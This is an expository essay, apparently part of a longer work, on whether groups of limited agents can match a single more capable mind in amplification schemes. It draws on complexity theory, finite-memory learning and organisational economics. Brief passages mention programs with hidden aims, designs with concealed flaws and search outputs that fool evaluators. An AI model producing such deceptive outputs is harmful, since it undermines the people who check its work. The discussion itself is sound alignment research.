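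Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether the group would simply fail. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018, but he expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him, and he wanted to know in advance which ones Yudkowsky would count. He said they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work". Shah, summarising the exchange, had a weak intuition that many important tasks don't split easily, but was optimistic that experiments could settle the question.

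Yudkowsky also understood that a realistic version would start with agents less intelligent than an average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. This is probably the weaker example, since someone could stumble on either in a day and explain it on a page. He had much more confidence in a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, so he doubted that a group could make up for both short lives and modest ability, but did not object to groups as such.

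Another of his arguments used the board game Go. Suppose a neural network chooses better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. One could train a second network to jump to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, and let it continue from there. Repeating this saves time, but it can't produce a better player than the first network would be if it ran forever. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, did not have this limit because the rules of Go always determined whether it had won, whereas a group of people answering a hard question has only its members' opinions to go by.

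Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the person think for arbitrarily long. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people, even those with little time, to reach good enough answers eventually. But it means that a group can at best equal one of its own members with unlimited time. If that member's thinking would level off below that of a more able mind, the group's will too.

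In a later discussion, Christiano answered the examples about calculus more directly. He argued that if people can write down an idea formally, they can easily divide it up. Suppose a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies constraints A and B. One member can be responsible for A and another for B, while a third reasons about the theory using short labels for the two. On this view, an expert's intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions that the formal steps would also reach.

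This works well for ideas that are already formal. But mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they gave it a rigorous foundation. Although Newton and Leibniz could not yet define it properly, they could tell a useful rule from a useless one, partly because they understood what calculus was for. The one-day agents would need some substitute for this judgement, and Christiano's answer doesn't supply one.

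### Is there a threshold?

Christiano's optimism depends on there being a universality threshold, a level of ability above which an agent, given enough time or enough copies, can reach anything that a more able agent can. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks that chimpanzees are below it and that most people past some level of intelligence are above it. *Are human brains universal* similarly suggests that a superintelligence might solve problems much more efficiently than human civilisation, but perhaps none that people could never solve. Chimpanzee society, by contrast, will never solve many of the problems that people have solved, unless chimpanzees evolve to be smarter.

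The history of computers shows that such a threshold can be sharp. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could only calculate certain mathematical tables. His later design, the Analytical Engine, could also read instructions from punched cards, choose which card to read next and punch new ones. With those additions, it could in principle have computed anything a modern computer can. The physicist David Deutsch calls this a "jump to universality".

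Computational universality is too weak a property to settle the dispute. Zhu's FAQ defines a universal reasoner as one that can carry out any Turing machine's computation by reflecting. A patient ten-year-old with a pencil can do that, and so can Yudkowsky's dog. The group also needs to be able to find good procedures, and nobody has shown that this ability has a similar threshold.

If such a threshold exists, it is probably not far below human ability, or some less intelligent ancestor would have crossed it first and built a civilisation. But then it is quite possible that the threshold lies within the human range and that some people fall below it. Critics of the idea challenge its defenders to teach quantum physics to somebody with an IQ of 85.

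Zhu's FAQ tries to make the threshold plausible with a calculation about Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The theorem remained unproved for more than 350 years. Zhu asks the reader to accept four claims:

1. A person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years.
2. A person with an IQ of 160 could do in 100 years what the person with an IQ of 180 could do in one.
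3. The same exchange rate holds between 140 and 160.
4. It also holds between 120 and 140.

A person with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The calculation is a useful reminder that nobody has good intuitions about 2 billion years of thought. But it works only if the exchange rate is finite at every rung, which the critics dispute. If some idea in the proof is permanently out of reach for the person with an IQ of 120, the rate at the last rung is infinite, which makes the total infinite too.

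The arithmetic also sets no lower limit on IQ. Three more rungs at the same rate would have somebody with an IQ of 60 prove the theorem in 2 quadrillion years, and further rungs would lead down to small children and chimpanzees. If chimpanzees are not universal, the exchange rate between IQ and time must break down at some point, and the ladder gives no reason to think that this point is below an IQ of 120.

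There is some evidence that ordinary people can understand the ideas of exceptional ones. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, and many teenagers now learn it in a year. But those teenagers learn a version that teachers have simplified over centuries, whereas Zhu's thinker has to discover the idea.

The ladder is also about one person who lives for 2 billion years and keeps learning. A relay of people who live for one day would need about 730 billion members to fill the same time, each starting with a knowledge of arithmetic. To cover this case, the argument needs a ladder whose rungs are lengths of life, and it would first have to show that some finite number of one-day people can do whatever a two-day person can do. That fails if some idea takes two days to learn and is useless when half learned.

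Even if every step held, the person with an IQ of 120 would take a million times as long to give answers as good as those of the person with an IQ of 180. Christiano can accept a very inefficient group because it only defines what an AI system should learn to imitate, but he thought that even a tenfold slowdown in the AI system itself would be almost fatal.

If the impoverished members were universal, someone could record a person's answers to a large but limited set of simple questions, and a system that only looked up those answers, often enough and in the right order, could behave as intelligently as one liked. *Universality and security amplification* calls such a set a "core" for reasoning and says that finding a small one seems to require a better understanding of intelligence. Christiano guessed that if amplification worked well, there was about an even chance that it would use a core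 that people understood rather than a messy one learned from human examples.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Another common reason for doubt, which Shah has described, is that some brilliant people seem to reach answers without intermediate steps. The usual example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who came to Cambridge in 1914. In a well-known story, a friend read him a magazine puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The task was to find the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right.

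Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. It gave the answer for every possible street length. When asked how he had done it, he said that as soon as he heard the problem he knew the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

The steps exist, though. If the street has *n* houses and the house is number *x*, the condition simplifies to

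*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2,

and a little more algebra turns this into

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1.

Number theorists would recognize this as a case of Pell's equation, which is usually solved here with the continued fraction for the square root of 2. The fractions obtained by cutting it off at successive points include 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. Taking 577/408 gives 2*n* + 1 = 577 and 2*x* = 408, so the street has 288 houses and the answer is house 204. An experienced number theorist could plausibly see all this within a minute.

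Other stories about Ramanujan's flashes of insight also look less mysterious on inspection. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy remarked that his taxi had the dull number 1729, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that can be written as the sum of two cubes in two different ways. He had already recorded this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out each step.

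So the objection fails as a claim that Ramanujan's results can't be broken into steps, but it's stronger as a point about practice. Most people know that 5 × 8 is 40 without noticing any calculation. Programmers know that 2¹⁰ is 1,024 in the same way, while others have to keep doubling. Ramanujan acquired far more powerful shortcuts over years of work, which somebody who lives for an hour or a day can't do. A group can start with experts, but they can't become much more expert.

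A group can sometimes search for the answer instead. It could give each possible street length *n* to a different member, who would check whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a square. With 451 members, it would find house 204 without any insight. The search gives Ramanujan's answer to the puzzle but not the formula, which covers streets of every length and shows how the puzzle is connected to the square root of 2.

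For harder problems, Christiano suggests that the group could draw its guesses from the sort of ideas people tend to propose, which should be more efficient than trying every possibility. The group would still need a reliable way to evaluate the guesses, because a very large search might turn up an answer that fools the evaluators into approving it. It is an open question whether members who each see only a small part of the answer can guard against this.

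### Understanding what another mind knows

If a group only runs a clever program and passes on its output, the program may know things that the group doesn't. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano defines a property that would rule this out, which he calls "ascription universality". A group has this property if, for any computation, a group with suitably more resources is at least as well informed as the computation. This must hold for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the computation. For example, one might say that a program knows a number is prime if it outputs 1 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime.

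"At least as well informed" also has a definition. Suppose an onlooker learns that the group's estimate of some quantity X is *x* and the program's is *y*. The group is the better informed if, from the onlooker's point of view,

expected value of X, given both estimates = *x*.

If the group puts the chance of rain at 70% and the program puts it at 20%, the onlooker should still say 70%. Any reason to move towards 20% would mean the program's estimate reflected something the group had missed. The full definition requires this for every quantity and a wide range of other information about the two sets of beliefs.

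This is a demanding answer to the second half of Yudkowsky's dilemma. Suppose a program proposes a computer design with a hidden flaw that lets an attacker take control. A group of clerks who run the program will hand over the design, but an ascription universal group will know about the flaw if the program does, or at least have good reason to think the design won't work.

Christiano's hardest case is what he calls "alien reasoning". A search through many programs finds one that is good at predicting whether the stock market will go up. The program fills in a large table of numbers, choosing the values that maximise a particular quantity while satisfying certain constraints. One entry is the prediction. The others may amount to accurate beliefs about all sorts of events, but none is labelled.

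The group can easily see from the program's record that its predictions are good. It is much harder to work out what the other entries refer to and whether to trust them. An argument for why the method works might be longer or harder to find than the method, and sometimes there may be none. Christiano hopes the group can search for labels that make sense of both the constraints and the successful predictions, and that this won't be much harder than finding the program. He admits this is speculative. He worries more about opaque programs that simply work than about programs that reach their methods by reasoning.

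The amount of computation the group needs is a further problem. Christiano wants a group with a budget of *kn* to be better informed than a similar group with a budget of *n*, where *k* is a fixed number. If *k* is 10, the group should need no more than 10 million steps to understand a computation of a million steps.

Wei Dai questioned this in a discussion of an imaginary AI that proves theorems in Ramanujan's style. To match it, HCH would have to find out how the AI works, understand why its methods succeed, and then reproduce them. Wei Dai found this plausible but saw no reason why it should be quick. The group might have to make sense of a convoluted algorithm, or develop a new theory of how to reason about unproved mathematical facts. The number of steps this takes could grow much faster than the number the AI takes to run. If it grew with the square, understanding a computation of a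 million steps would take a trillion steps.

Another participant in the discussion replied with a weaker rule, under which the group refuses to use any computation it can't understand within its budget, treating it as a possible danger. This could protect the group from a program with hidden aims. But the group would also reject a theorem-prover with no hidden aims if its methods were too hard to follow, and would lose any theorems that only those methods could find with a reasonable amount of computation.

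## How little can each member remember before the group fails?

The argument about calculus and one-day lives remains informal, partly because nobody has a unit for understanding. Memory is easier to measure. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, and researchers have worked out exactly what certain groups can do when each member has only a few bits. The results often depend on very small differences.

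### A line of people with weak clues

*On Learning with Finite Memory* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2012) studies an endless line of agents deciding a yes-or-no question, such as whether a therapy works. Each agent gets a private clue, sees the decisions of the previous *K* agents and announces its own decision. The clues are independent, and none can be stronger than a fixed limit. The group succeeds if the chance that the *n*th agent decides correctly approaches 100% as *n* grows.

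Suppose each clue is right 60% of the time. A single mind that saw 1,000 clues and went with the majority would be wrong about once in 10 billion cases.

If *K* is 1, each member sees only one bit from the past, and no rule lets the group succeed. If all members follow their own clues, each is right 60% of the time. If they all copy the member before them, the line repeats the first member's guess forever, which is also right 60% of the time. Members could instead copy the previous guess unless their own clue disagrees, and in that case switch one time in a hundred. Each member then has a 0.6% chance of switching if the previous guess is wrong and a 0.4% chance if it is right, so in the long run the line is still right 60% of the time. Making switches rarer reduces both chances by the same factor, which leaves the long-run accuracy unchanged.

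Rules that change along the line fail too. The members must never stop switching, or the line could freeze on the wrong answer. But switches must become ever rarer, or the members would keep making mistakes at the same rate. Because the clues are weak, the chance that a member switches to "yes" when the truth is "no" is always at least a fixed fraction of the chance when the truth is "yes". Drakopoulos and colleagues divide the line into stretches with about the same total chance of switching, and prove that the chance of ending a stretch on the wrong answer never falls below a certain level.

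If *K* is 2, they can design a rule that works. Two decisions form four possible patterns. Two yeses or two noes indicate the line's current answer, which leaves the mixed patterns free to signal that a search for contrary evidence is under way. If the current answer is "no", a search goes like this:

1. At a scheduled place in the line, a member whose clue says "yes" occasionally announces "yes", using a random number to decide when.
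2. The next member sees "no, yes" and announces "no", whatever their clue.
3. The member after that sees "yes, no" and announces "yes" only if their own clue says "yes".
4. The second and third steps repeat until the stretch ends. If one of the clues that count says "no", two noes appear in a row and everyone goes back to "no". If they all say "yes", the line's answer changes to "yes".

The line alternates between stretches that search in one direction and stretches that search in the other. The method works because a run of matching clues is much stronger evidence than a single clue. Ten yes-clues in a row are about 58 times as likely if the truth is "yes" as if it is "no". The required runs lengthen slowly enough that the line has endless chances to leave a wrong answer, but fast enough that it leaves the right one only a finite number of times.

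The scheme is extremely slow. With these 60% clues, the line would go through about 10^222 rounds of searching before a search needed ten clues. Drakopoulos and colleagues consider the scheme to be of theoretical interest only and don't expect improvements in its speed to be worthwhile. Since the searches never stop, some members will keep announcing the wrong answer. The paper proves that, for every *K*, no rule can guarantee that all decisions are correct from some point on.

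The rule also requires memory that the count of two visible decisions doesn't include. It depends on a member's place in the line, so each member has to know their position and what the schedule requires there.

The information theorist Thomas Cover had already studied essentially the same problem with a single agent that acts repeatedly but remembers only its last decision. That agent also fails, so the failure at *K* = 1 shouldn't be blamed on dividing the work among many people. Earlier researchers had also found that a line can learn, in a slightly different sense, if each message can take three values instead of two.

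The designed rule requires some members to announce an answer that is probably wrong so that later members can benefit. Members who care only about being right themselves won't do this. They copy their predecessors' answer once the agreement behind it outweighs any clue they could receive.

Drakopoulos and colleagues therefore considered more generous members, who also care about every later decision, though each decision counts a little less than the one before. Suppose each counts 90% as much. If the group were learning, a member far down the line who saw a row of yeses would be almost certain that "yes" was right. Announcing "yes" would then be worth nearly 10 points (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10), while "no" would be worth at most about 9, because the member would give up their own correct decision. So everyone would copy, the searches would stop, and the line could get stuck on the wrong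 answer. The group fails for every *K* in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no member could do better by changing only their own rule.

### A flock of birds that meet at random

In *Computation in Networks of Passively Mobile Finite-State Sensors*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues studied agents that, unlike the members of the line, have no fixed order. They imagined a flock of birds, each carrying a tiny sensor that detects whether the bird has a raised temperature. Two sensors can exchange information when their birds meet, but nobody controls which birds meet. The sensors are identical, and each has a fixed number of possible states, however large the flock. Such a system is called a population protocol.

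One question is whether at least 5% of the birds have a raised temperature. Nobody knows the size of the flock, and no sensor can count that far, but the sensors can still find the answer by using tokens. Each sick bird starts with 19 tokens and each healthy bird with none. When a bird with tokens meets an unmarked healthy bird, it uses up one token to mark that bird. If at least one bird in 20 is sick, there are enough tokens to mark every healthy bird. Otherwise, the tokens run out first. With a few more rules for spreading the result, every sensor eventually shows the right answer, and none has to count higher than 19.

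Angluin and three colleagues proved in *The computational power of population protocols* that such groups can compute exactly the properties expressible with addition, comparison and remainders. They can find out whether sick birds outnumber healthy ones, or whether the number of sick birds is odd, but not whether the number of brown birds equals the number of white birds times the number of black birds. No set of rules removes this limit, so it is an obstruction in Christiano's sense.

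In *Passively Mobile Communicating Machines that Use Restricted Space*, Chatzigiannakis, Michail and colleagues (2010) studied groups in which each member's memory can grow with the size of the group, *n*. They found that the extra memory makes no difference if it grows more slowly than log log *n*, the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. For a billion members, log *n* is about 30 bits and log log *n* is about 5.

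The proof works by counting how many members it takes to produce a given memory state. A new state appears only when two members in existing states meet. If each of those states takes at most 100 members to produce, the new one takes at most 200, so the number can at most double with each new state. Four bits allow 16 states, so producing any one of them takes at most 2^16, or 65,536, members. A group more than twice that size can produce any two states in separate halves, and members in those two states can then meet.

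Now suppose memory grows so slowly that all large groups are in this position. For a larger group to reach a new state, two members in old states would have to meet and produce it, but the same meeting could already have happened in the smaller group. So the list of states stops growing, and a fixed amount of memory would serve the members equally well.

At log log *n* bits, this argument breaks down, since 5 bits allow 32 states and 2^32 is more than 4 billion. Chatzigiannakis and colleagues show, for example, that a flock can then test whether the number of sick birds is a power of two. Each sick bird starts with a token of size 1. When two birds with tokens of equal size meet, one bird combines them into a single token and the other keeps nothing. Six tokens become three of size 2, and then one of size 4 and one of size 2, which can't combine. Eight tokens end up as a single token of size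 8. So the number is a power of two exactly when one token is left. A bird only needs to store how many times its token has doubled. In a flock of a billion that is at most 29 times, which fits into 5 bits.

The next threshold is log *n* bits, which is enough for each member to store a unique number. All members start with the number 0, and whenever two members with the same number meet, one of them adds 1 to its number. Eventually, all the numbers are different. The members can't tell when the numbering is complete, so they restart their computation whenever a meeting reveals that it wasn't. Once their numbers are all different, they can act as the squares of one long tape.

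| Memory per member | For a billion members | What the group can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Less than log log *n* | Less than about 5 bits | Only sums, comparisons and remainders |
| About log log *n* | About 5 bits | Some further properties, such as powers of two |
| About log *n* | 30 bits or a few times that | What one machine with a good part of the group's combined memory could |

The thresholds are growth rates, so the figures for a billion members show the rough scale, not exact cut-offs. The last row applies to questions whose answer doesn't depend on which member received which input, because the members start out identical. The machine in that row can also guess, which makes it somewhat more powerful than an ordinary one.

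Names matter so much because members in the same state are interchangeable without them. A billion members with 5 bits each have 5 billion bits between them, but without names, the group can record information only in how many members are in each of the 32 states, and those counts fit in fewer than 1,000 bits. With 60 bits each, members can use 30 for a name and 30 for work, which gives the group about 30 billion usable bits. Consistent with this, *Homonym Population Protocols* (2016) showed that groups at the lower threshold match a single machine whose memory is some fixed power of log *n*.

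These results assume unlimited time and members that never malfunction. The group's answer eventually stops changing, but the members may never know that it has. Chatzigiannakis and colleagues also cite a finding that basic population protocols can tolerate only a fixed number of breakdowns, however large the group, and cannot tolerate even one member that behaves arbitrarily.

### Five positions are enough

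Five bits of memory per member were not enough for the birds to act as one machine. A relay whose members know their positions in it can do so with less than three bits per member.

Members of a group could share a board with five numbered positions and a single counter. They come up one at a time, and each looks at one yes-or-no input, moves the counter according to a fixed instruction and leaves. The counter's position is the only information passed from one member to the next, which is about as little as they could pass on.

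Such a relay can find out whether most of a long list of votes are yeses without being astronomically long. Barrington (1986) proved this in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, disproving what UMass' *Lecture 17*, a set of course notes, calls the "natural conjecture". Five positions are enough to evaluate any formula built from AND, OR and NOT, and the relay is of reasonable length if the formula is shallow. A formula's depth is the number of operations on the longest route from an input to the final answer.

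The heart of the proof is a way to compute "A and B" in four steps. It uses two moves:

- The A-move takes the counter from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1.
- The B-move takes it from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1.

The first member makes the A-move if A is true and otherwise does nothing. The second does the same with the B-move and B. The third reverses the A-move if A is true, and the fourth reverses the B-move if B is true. If the counter starts at 1, it goes through these positions:

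| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Only A true | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B true | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only one input is true, its move and the reversal cancel out, so the counter ends at position 1. If both are true, the moves don't cancel out, and the counter ends at position 3. The counter therefore ends away from position 1 exactly when A and B are both true, although no member has seen both inputs.

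The trick also works when A and B are themselves long formulas. When both are true, the four steps together take the counter from 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is a cycle through all five positions, like the A-move, and relabelling the positions turns it into any other such cycle. A four-step sequence can therefore replace a single move in a larger one. NOT requires changing only the last instruction, and OR follows from AND and NOT. With four positions, the trick would eventually fail, because nesting it deeply enough always produces a move that leaves every position unchanged.

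Each level of the formula multiplies the relay's length by at most four, so a formula of depth *d* needs at most 4^*d* members. A formula of depth 10 can combine 1,024 inputs with a relay of up to about a million members, while one of depth 100 could need about 10^60. Majority voting has shallow formulas, so the relay can find the winner of an election even though its counter has only five positions.

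Barrington sketched this proof in a comment on the blog post *Barrington's Theorem* (2008). The post also mentions a related result by Jin-Yi Cai and Merrick Furst that a fixed number of bits and little more than a clock are enough to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class that trees of polynomial depth reach. In both cases, the schedule contains much of what the members can't remember. The instruction for step 700,000 depends on where that step falls in the formula, which somebody has worked out in advance. Members also look at the same input many times, whereas each clue in the line studied by Drakopoulos and colleagues is available only once.

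No move in the relay sends two different positions to the same place, so a counter that is in the wrong place at one step will still be in the wrong place at the end, unless a second mistake happens to correct it. If each member of the million-step relay had a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake, about 65% of runs would contain at least one.

### A trillion steps in a small notebook

Shallow formulas cover only part of what a single mind might do. For long computations in general, the question is how large a notebook a relay of clerks needs to share. A computation of a trillion steps could write on as many as a trillion squares of paper. In 1975, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that *t* steps never require more than about *t*/log *t* squares, which is about 25 billion for a trillion steps.

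Nobody improved on this general result for 50 years. Then Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that about

√(*t* log *t*)

squares are enough. For a trillion steps, this is about 6 million, leaving aside constant factors. According to Williams, most researchers had apparently believed for decades that no saving on this scale was possible.

The proof divides the computation into blocks of *b* steps. A marker on a tape moves at most one square per step, so each block touches only a few short stretches of tape. What happens in a block depends only on how the previous block ended and what was last written on those stretches. Each block therefore depends on a few earlier ones, which in turn depend on a few still earlier ones, forming a tree with the final block at the top and about *t*/*b* levels below it.

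Going through the tree in the obvious way saves nothing. The clerks work down one branch at a time and have to keep a result of about *b* squares at each level, which comes to *b* × *t*/*b* = *t* squares in all. Williams could do better because of a discovery about such trees by Cook and Mertz, in *Tree Evaluation Is in Space O(log n · log log n)*. In their method, the clerks need space for only a few full-sized results, which they use again at every level. Each level then adds only a small counter of about log *b* bits. The total is roughly

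*b* + (*t*/*b*) × log *b*.

Larger blocks increase the first term, and smaller blocks increase the second. The two terms balance when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*), which gives Williams's bound.

It may seem impossible to use a full notebook as working space without losing what is in it. A small example illustrates the principle. Suppose that two squares already hold the numbers *x* and *y*, which somebody else needs later. A clerk wants the product of two new numbers, *a* and *b*, which is the same as "*a* and *b*" if both are 0 or 1. The clerk adds the new numbers to the old ones, multiplies, and subtracts the additions again, in different combinations:

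(*x* + *a*)(*y* + *b*) − (*x* + *a*)*y* − *x*(*y* + *b*) + *xy* = *ab*.

If *x* is 7, *y* is 4, and *a* and *b* are both 1, this gives 40 − 32 − 35 + 28 = 1. The old numbers cancel out, and at the end both squares hold what they held before. Barrington's four steps follow a similar pattern of doing and undoing. Cook and Mertz use a more general cancellation that works for functions of many bits at once. They multiply the old contents by a series of different factors and add up the results.

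Saving paper this way takes an enormous amount of time, because the clerks don't keep intermediate results and have to work out the same ones over and over. Evaluating just one block in the form that the cancellation requires takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with *b*. If *b* is 6 million, that number has nearly two million digits. The relay would match the single mind's answers but take far longer to produce them.

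The result also depends on how the computation uses its memory. Williams doesn't know how to extend it to every computer that can jump straight to any place in its memory, because a block might then depend on very many earlier blocks. The result does extend to computers whose jumps are easy to predict. A researcher who remembers a relevant page from years ago makes a jump that would be hard to predict.

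Williams uses the same theorem to derive a limit on members with plenty of memory but little time. Some problems can be solved with about *n* squares of paper but take nearly *n*² steps by any method. A member with a modest notebook and unlimited time can solve these problems, but a member limited to far fewer steps can't, even with plenty of memory.

Researchers have since refined several parts of this work:

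- Goldreich, in *Solving Tree Evaluation in o(log n · log log n) space*, slightly reduced the memory that the trees need.
- Shalunov's *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025) improved the bound for circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations.
- *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) gives the first method that evaluates these trees with almost as little memory and also in polynomial time.

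With the last of these, saving memory takes much less extra time for trees of ordinary size. But the trees in Williams's simulation are exponentially large, so a time polynomial in their size is still astronomical. Williams's bound was still the record in August 2026, according to *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems. A claimed improvement to √*t* had been withdrawn that January because of an error.

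Williams remarks that the order of the discoveries was lucky. If somebody had found the link between long computations and trees first, researchers would have known that evaluating the trees with so little memory would overturn a 50-year-old record. They would probably have taken this as a sign that nobody could do it, and some might have stopped trying.

### Designed from outside

Adding a second visible decision, a few more bits per bird or a fifth position on the board can turn failure into success. Barrington and Williams both proved results that contradicted what experts expected, so an intuition that some group of forgetful members could never manage a task is weak evidence that it can't. Still, the birds with fixed memories can't multiply, and the line with *K* = 1 can't learn. These thresholds are sharp, like Christiano's universality threshold, but they concern memory rather than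 the ability to find new ideas.

In the successful cases, somebody who understood the whole task designed the rules. No member of Barrington's relay could work out why the third step reverses the first, and no clerk with a borrowed square could discover the cancellation while doing the calculation. As with the trees of HCH, the theorems require only that a good strategy exists. Of the four results, only the one about the line also covers whether members would choose the rule themselves. They don't, even when they care about those who come after them. Drakopoulos and colleagues leave open whether different rewards could lead members to choose it, but somebody would have to design those rewards too.

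## When does a hierarchy make up for the limits of its members?

Few organisations have a theorem for dividing their work. They usually have a hierarchy instead, in which small units make up larger ones, which make up still larger ones. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, gave the classic argument for this arrangement in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He applied the argument to cells and empires as well as to firms.

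### Two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so after a call he may have to put hundreds of parts together again. Hora designed his so that ten parts make a subassembly that holds together, ten subassemblies make a larger one, and ten of those make the watch. After a call, he has to redo only the few pieces he was joining.

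Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time one of them adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which happens about 4 times in 100,000 attempts. Hora completes a group of ten about 9 times in 10. Simon's comparison has three steps:

1. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete an assembly.
2. Each interruption costs him about 20 times as much work, or 100 parts instead of 5.
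3. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes only one.

This gives 20,000 × 20 / 111, or about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000. The figure overstates Hora's advantage because it counts five parts for each of his attempts, though most attempts succeed and use all ten. If we count every part they put in place, Tempus places about 2.3 million and Hora about 1,170, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

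Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call per 1,000 parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If it never rings, Hora is slower, because he has to join 110 subassemblies as well as 1,000 parts.

A member with a tight time limit is certain to be interrupted. Work survives the handoff if it has reached a stable form, such as a proved lemma or a tested component. Otherwise the next member has to start again. If an idea can't be passed on half learned, Yudkowsky's people who live for one day lose their progress on it, just as Tempus loses an unfinished watch when he puts it down. But Hora already knew how to design a watch that could be built in stable groups of ten parts. The arithmetic shows how much a good division helps, but not how hard it is to find one.

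Simon's other example is about searching. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. Ten burglars could take one dial each, and none would need to know the whole combination.

The clicks stand for signs of progress. Simon thought that even the most insightful human problem solving is only trial and error guided by such signs and by past experience. Levin search treats every problem as a safe without clicks. Bostrom describes problems with many interlocking parts and no steps that can be checked independently. If such problems exist, they actually lack clicks, and a hierarchy would not help solve them.

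### Strong links within, weak links between

A system is nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not zero. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. The cubicles start at 10° and 30° in one room and at 20° and 40° in the other. A few hours later, both cubicles in the first room are at about 20° and both in the second are at about 30°. After a few days the whole building is at 25°. Each room at first behaves almost as if the other didn't exist, and in the long run the other room affects it only through its average temperature. So after the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict all later temperatures.

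This is the ideal case for a group of limited agents. One member can look after each room without knowing about the other rooms, and can report the room's state in a single number. If the walls let heat through as easily as the partitions, one number per room would not be enough, and every member would need to know about the cubicles next door.

Simon admits that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but argues that such systems are common in nature because complex things that form in stable stages are the ones that have had time to evolve. Even his social examples don't fit exactly, since most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers are closely linked to nearly all of them.

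The explanation is plausible for organisms and firms, which developed in stages. It gives less reason to expect that a new scientific problem will divide neatly, since nothing has selected the problem for being easy to divide.

### Adding up a thousand numbers

Economists later worked out how much a hierarchy can gain when the division is known. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judged a hierarchy by how many managers it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

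Suppose a firm has to add up 1,024 sales figures, and a manager can add one number a minute to a running total. One manager needs 1,024 minutes. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe how to build Radner's fastest hierarchy. With 32 managers, it works like this:

1. Each manager adds up 32 figures, which takes 32 minutes.
2. Every second manager passes their subtotal to a neighbour, who takes one minute to add it to their own. This leaves 16 subtotals.
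3. The managers who still hold subtotals repeat the process, leaving 8, then 4, then 2, then 1. This takes four more minutes.

The group finishes in 37 minutes. In general, *P* managers need

*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*

minutes to add up *N* numbers, if *P* is a power of two that divides *N*. Each handoff adds one minute of work, because somebody has to read the subtotal.

| Managers | Minutes until the answer | Total minutes of work |
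|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 37 | 1,055 |
| 256 | 12 | 1,279 |
| 512 | 11 | 1,535 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 2,047 |

With 32 managers, the firm gets its answer 28 times as fast for 3% more work. This is about as close as a group can come to matching a single mind for a comparable amount of work. Adding managers beyond 512 brings no further gain. Van Zandt and Radner (1996) point out in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* that the time must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*, however many managers the firm employs.

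In the fastest hierarchy, the top manager adds raw figures like everyone else and then receives reports from five people of different ranks, so the structure doesn't look much like an ordinary organisation chart. A boss with 32 subordinates on one level would need 64 minutes, because the boss would wait while they added their figures and then add all 32 subtotals alone.

The method works because neither the order nor the grouping of the numbers affects their sum. Managers also need hardly any memory, because a subtotal is a single number however many figures went into it. Both points also hold for finding the largest of many numbers.

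Schulte and Grüner also studied managers who sometimes make mistakes. The managers look for the best of many projects by comparing two at a time, and a mistake means discarding the better one. Suppose there are 1,024 projects and each comparison goes wrong 10% of the time. By Schulte and Grüner's formula, a single manager who compares each new project with the favourite so far has less than a 1% chance of ending up with the best one. The chance rises to 16% with 32 managers and 35% with 512.

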